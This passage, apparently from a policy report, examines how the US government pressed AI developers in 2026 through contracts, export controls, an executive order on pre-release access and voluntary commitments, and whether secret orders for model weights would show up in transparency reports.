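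These figures would not reveal a demand for weights. Both companies publish them in reports on requests for user data, and both count the accounts involved. A secret order for a model file might add one to the number of demands and nothing to the number of accounts, and both ranges would stay the same. OpenAI's policy for government requests likewise covers only information about users. The reports are therefore no evidence that anyone has demanded weights, and only weak evidence that no one has.

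### What Washington used openly in 2026

The government pressed AI developers hard in 2026, but the tools it used publicly were contracts, export controls and voluntary agreements. Chavez distinguishes a "kill switch" that cuts off service from a "long arm" that reaches customers' data, two powers that European officials tend to confuse. The year's most dramatic episode involved the kill switch.

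The government had used Anthropic's models in classified systems for years, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, jhallard writes. In March the department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A court later blocked the resulting sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

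The department wanted freer use of a model it could already run. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the conflict as one over who sets the boundaries of acceptable use. FISA came up as a source of material for the model to read. According to an account quoted by Restore the Fourth, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the NSA could use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* likewise discusses the danger of running language models over huge stores of intercepted communications. A reader skimming such headlines could easily think that FISA had been used to get the model.

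**Voluntary access before release.** On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for developers to give the government access to advanced models before releasing them. The law firm HSF Kramer describes reviews of up to 30 days, focused on cybersecurity and other national security risks. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Testers can usually do these reviews through a developer's own servers, without a copy of the weights. The detailed procedures were still unpublished in late June, so the government could still have asked for a copy, but the order did not require developers to agree.

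HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is, given what happened ten days later. That doubt deserves weight because a developer that fears losing its foreign market might hand over far more than any surveillance statute could compel.

In an export-control directive on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get hold of the models. In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and that the ban covered its own foreign employees. The company believed the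 government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), reported that Anthropic had notified the government several times before releasing Fable 5 and heard no objection. The government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

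This was the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market, and it shows how much power the government has over a developer even without obtaining the weights. The order was meant to keep other people from using the models, and the government did not ask for a copy. It worked only because Anthropic alone could switch the models off. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that controls imposed after release won't always succeed, particularly for open-source models or where the weights are otherwise known.

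Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. This gave the government a say over who could use the models, though OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process permanent.

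On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps concern how companies control their own models, and none of them transfers weights to the government.

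A secret order could have accompanied any of these episodes. Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived, but it could not have done the same with a classified FISA order. Under its current reporting schedule, its first figure covering 2026 would not be due until 2028 and would be a range starting at zero.
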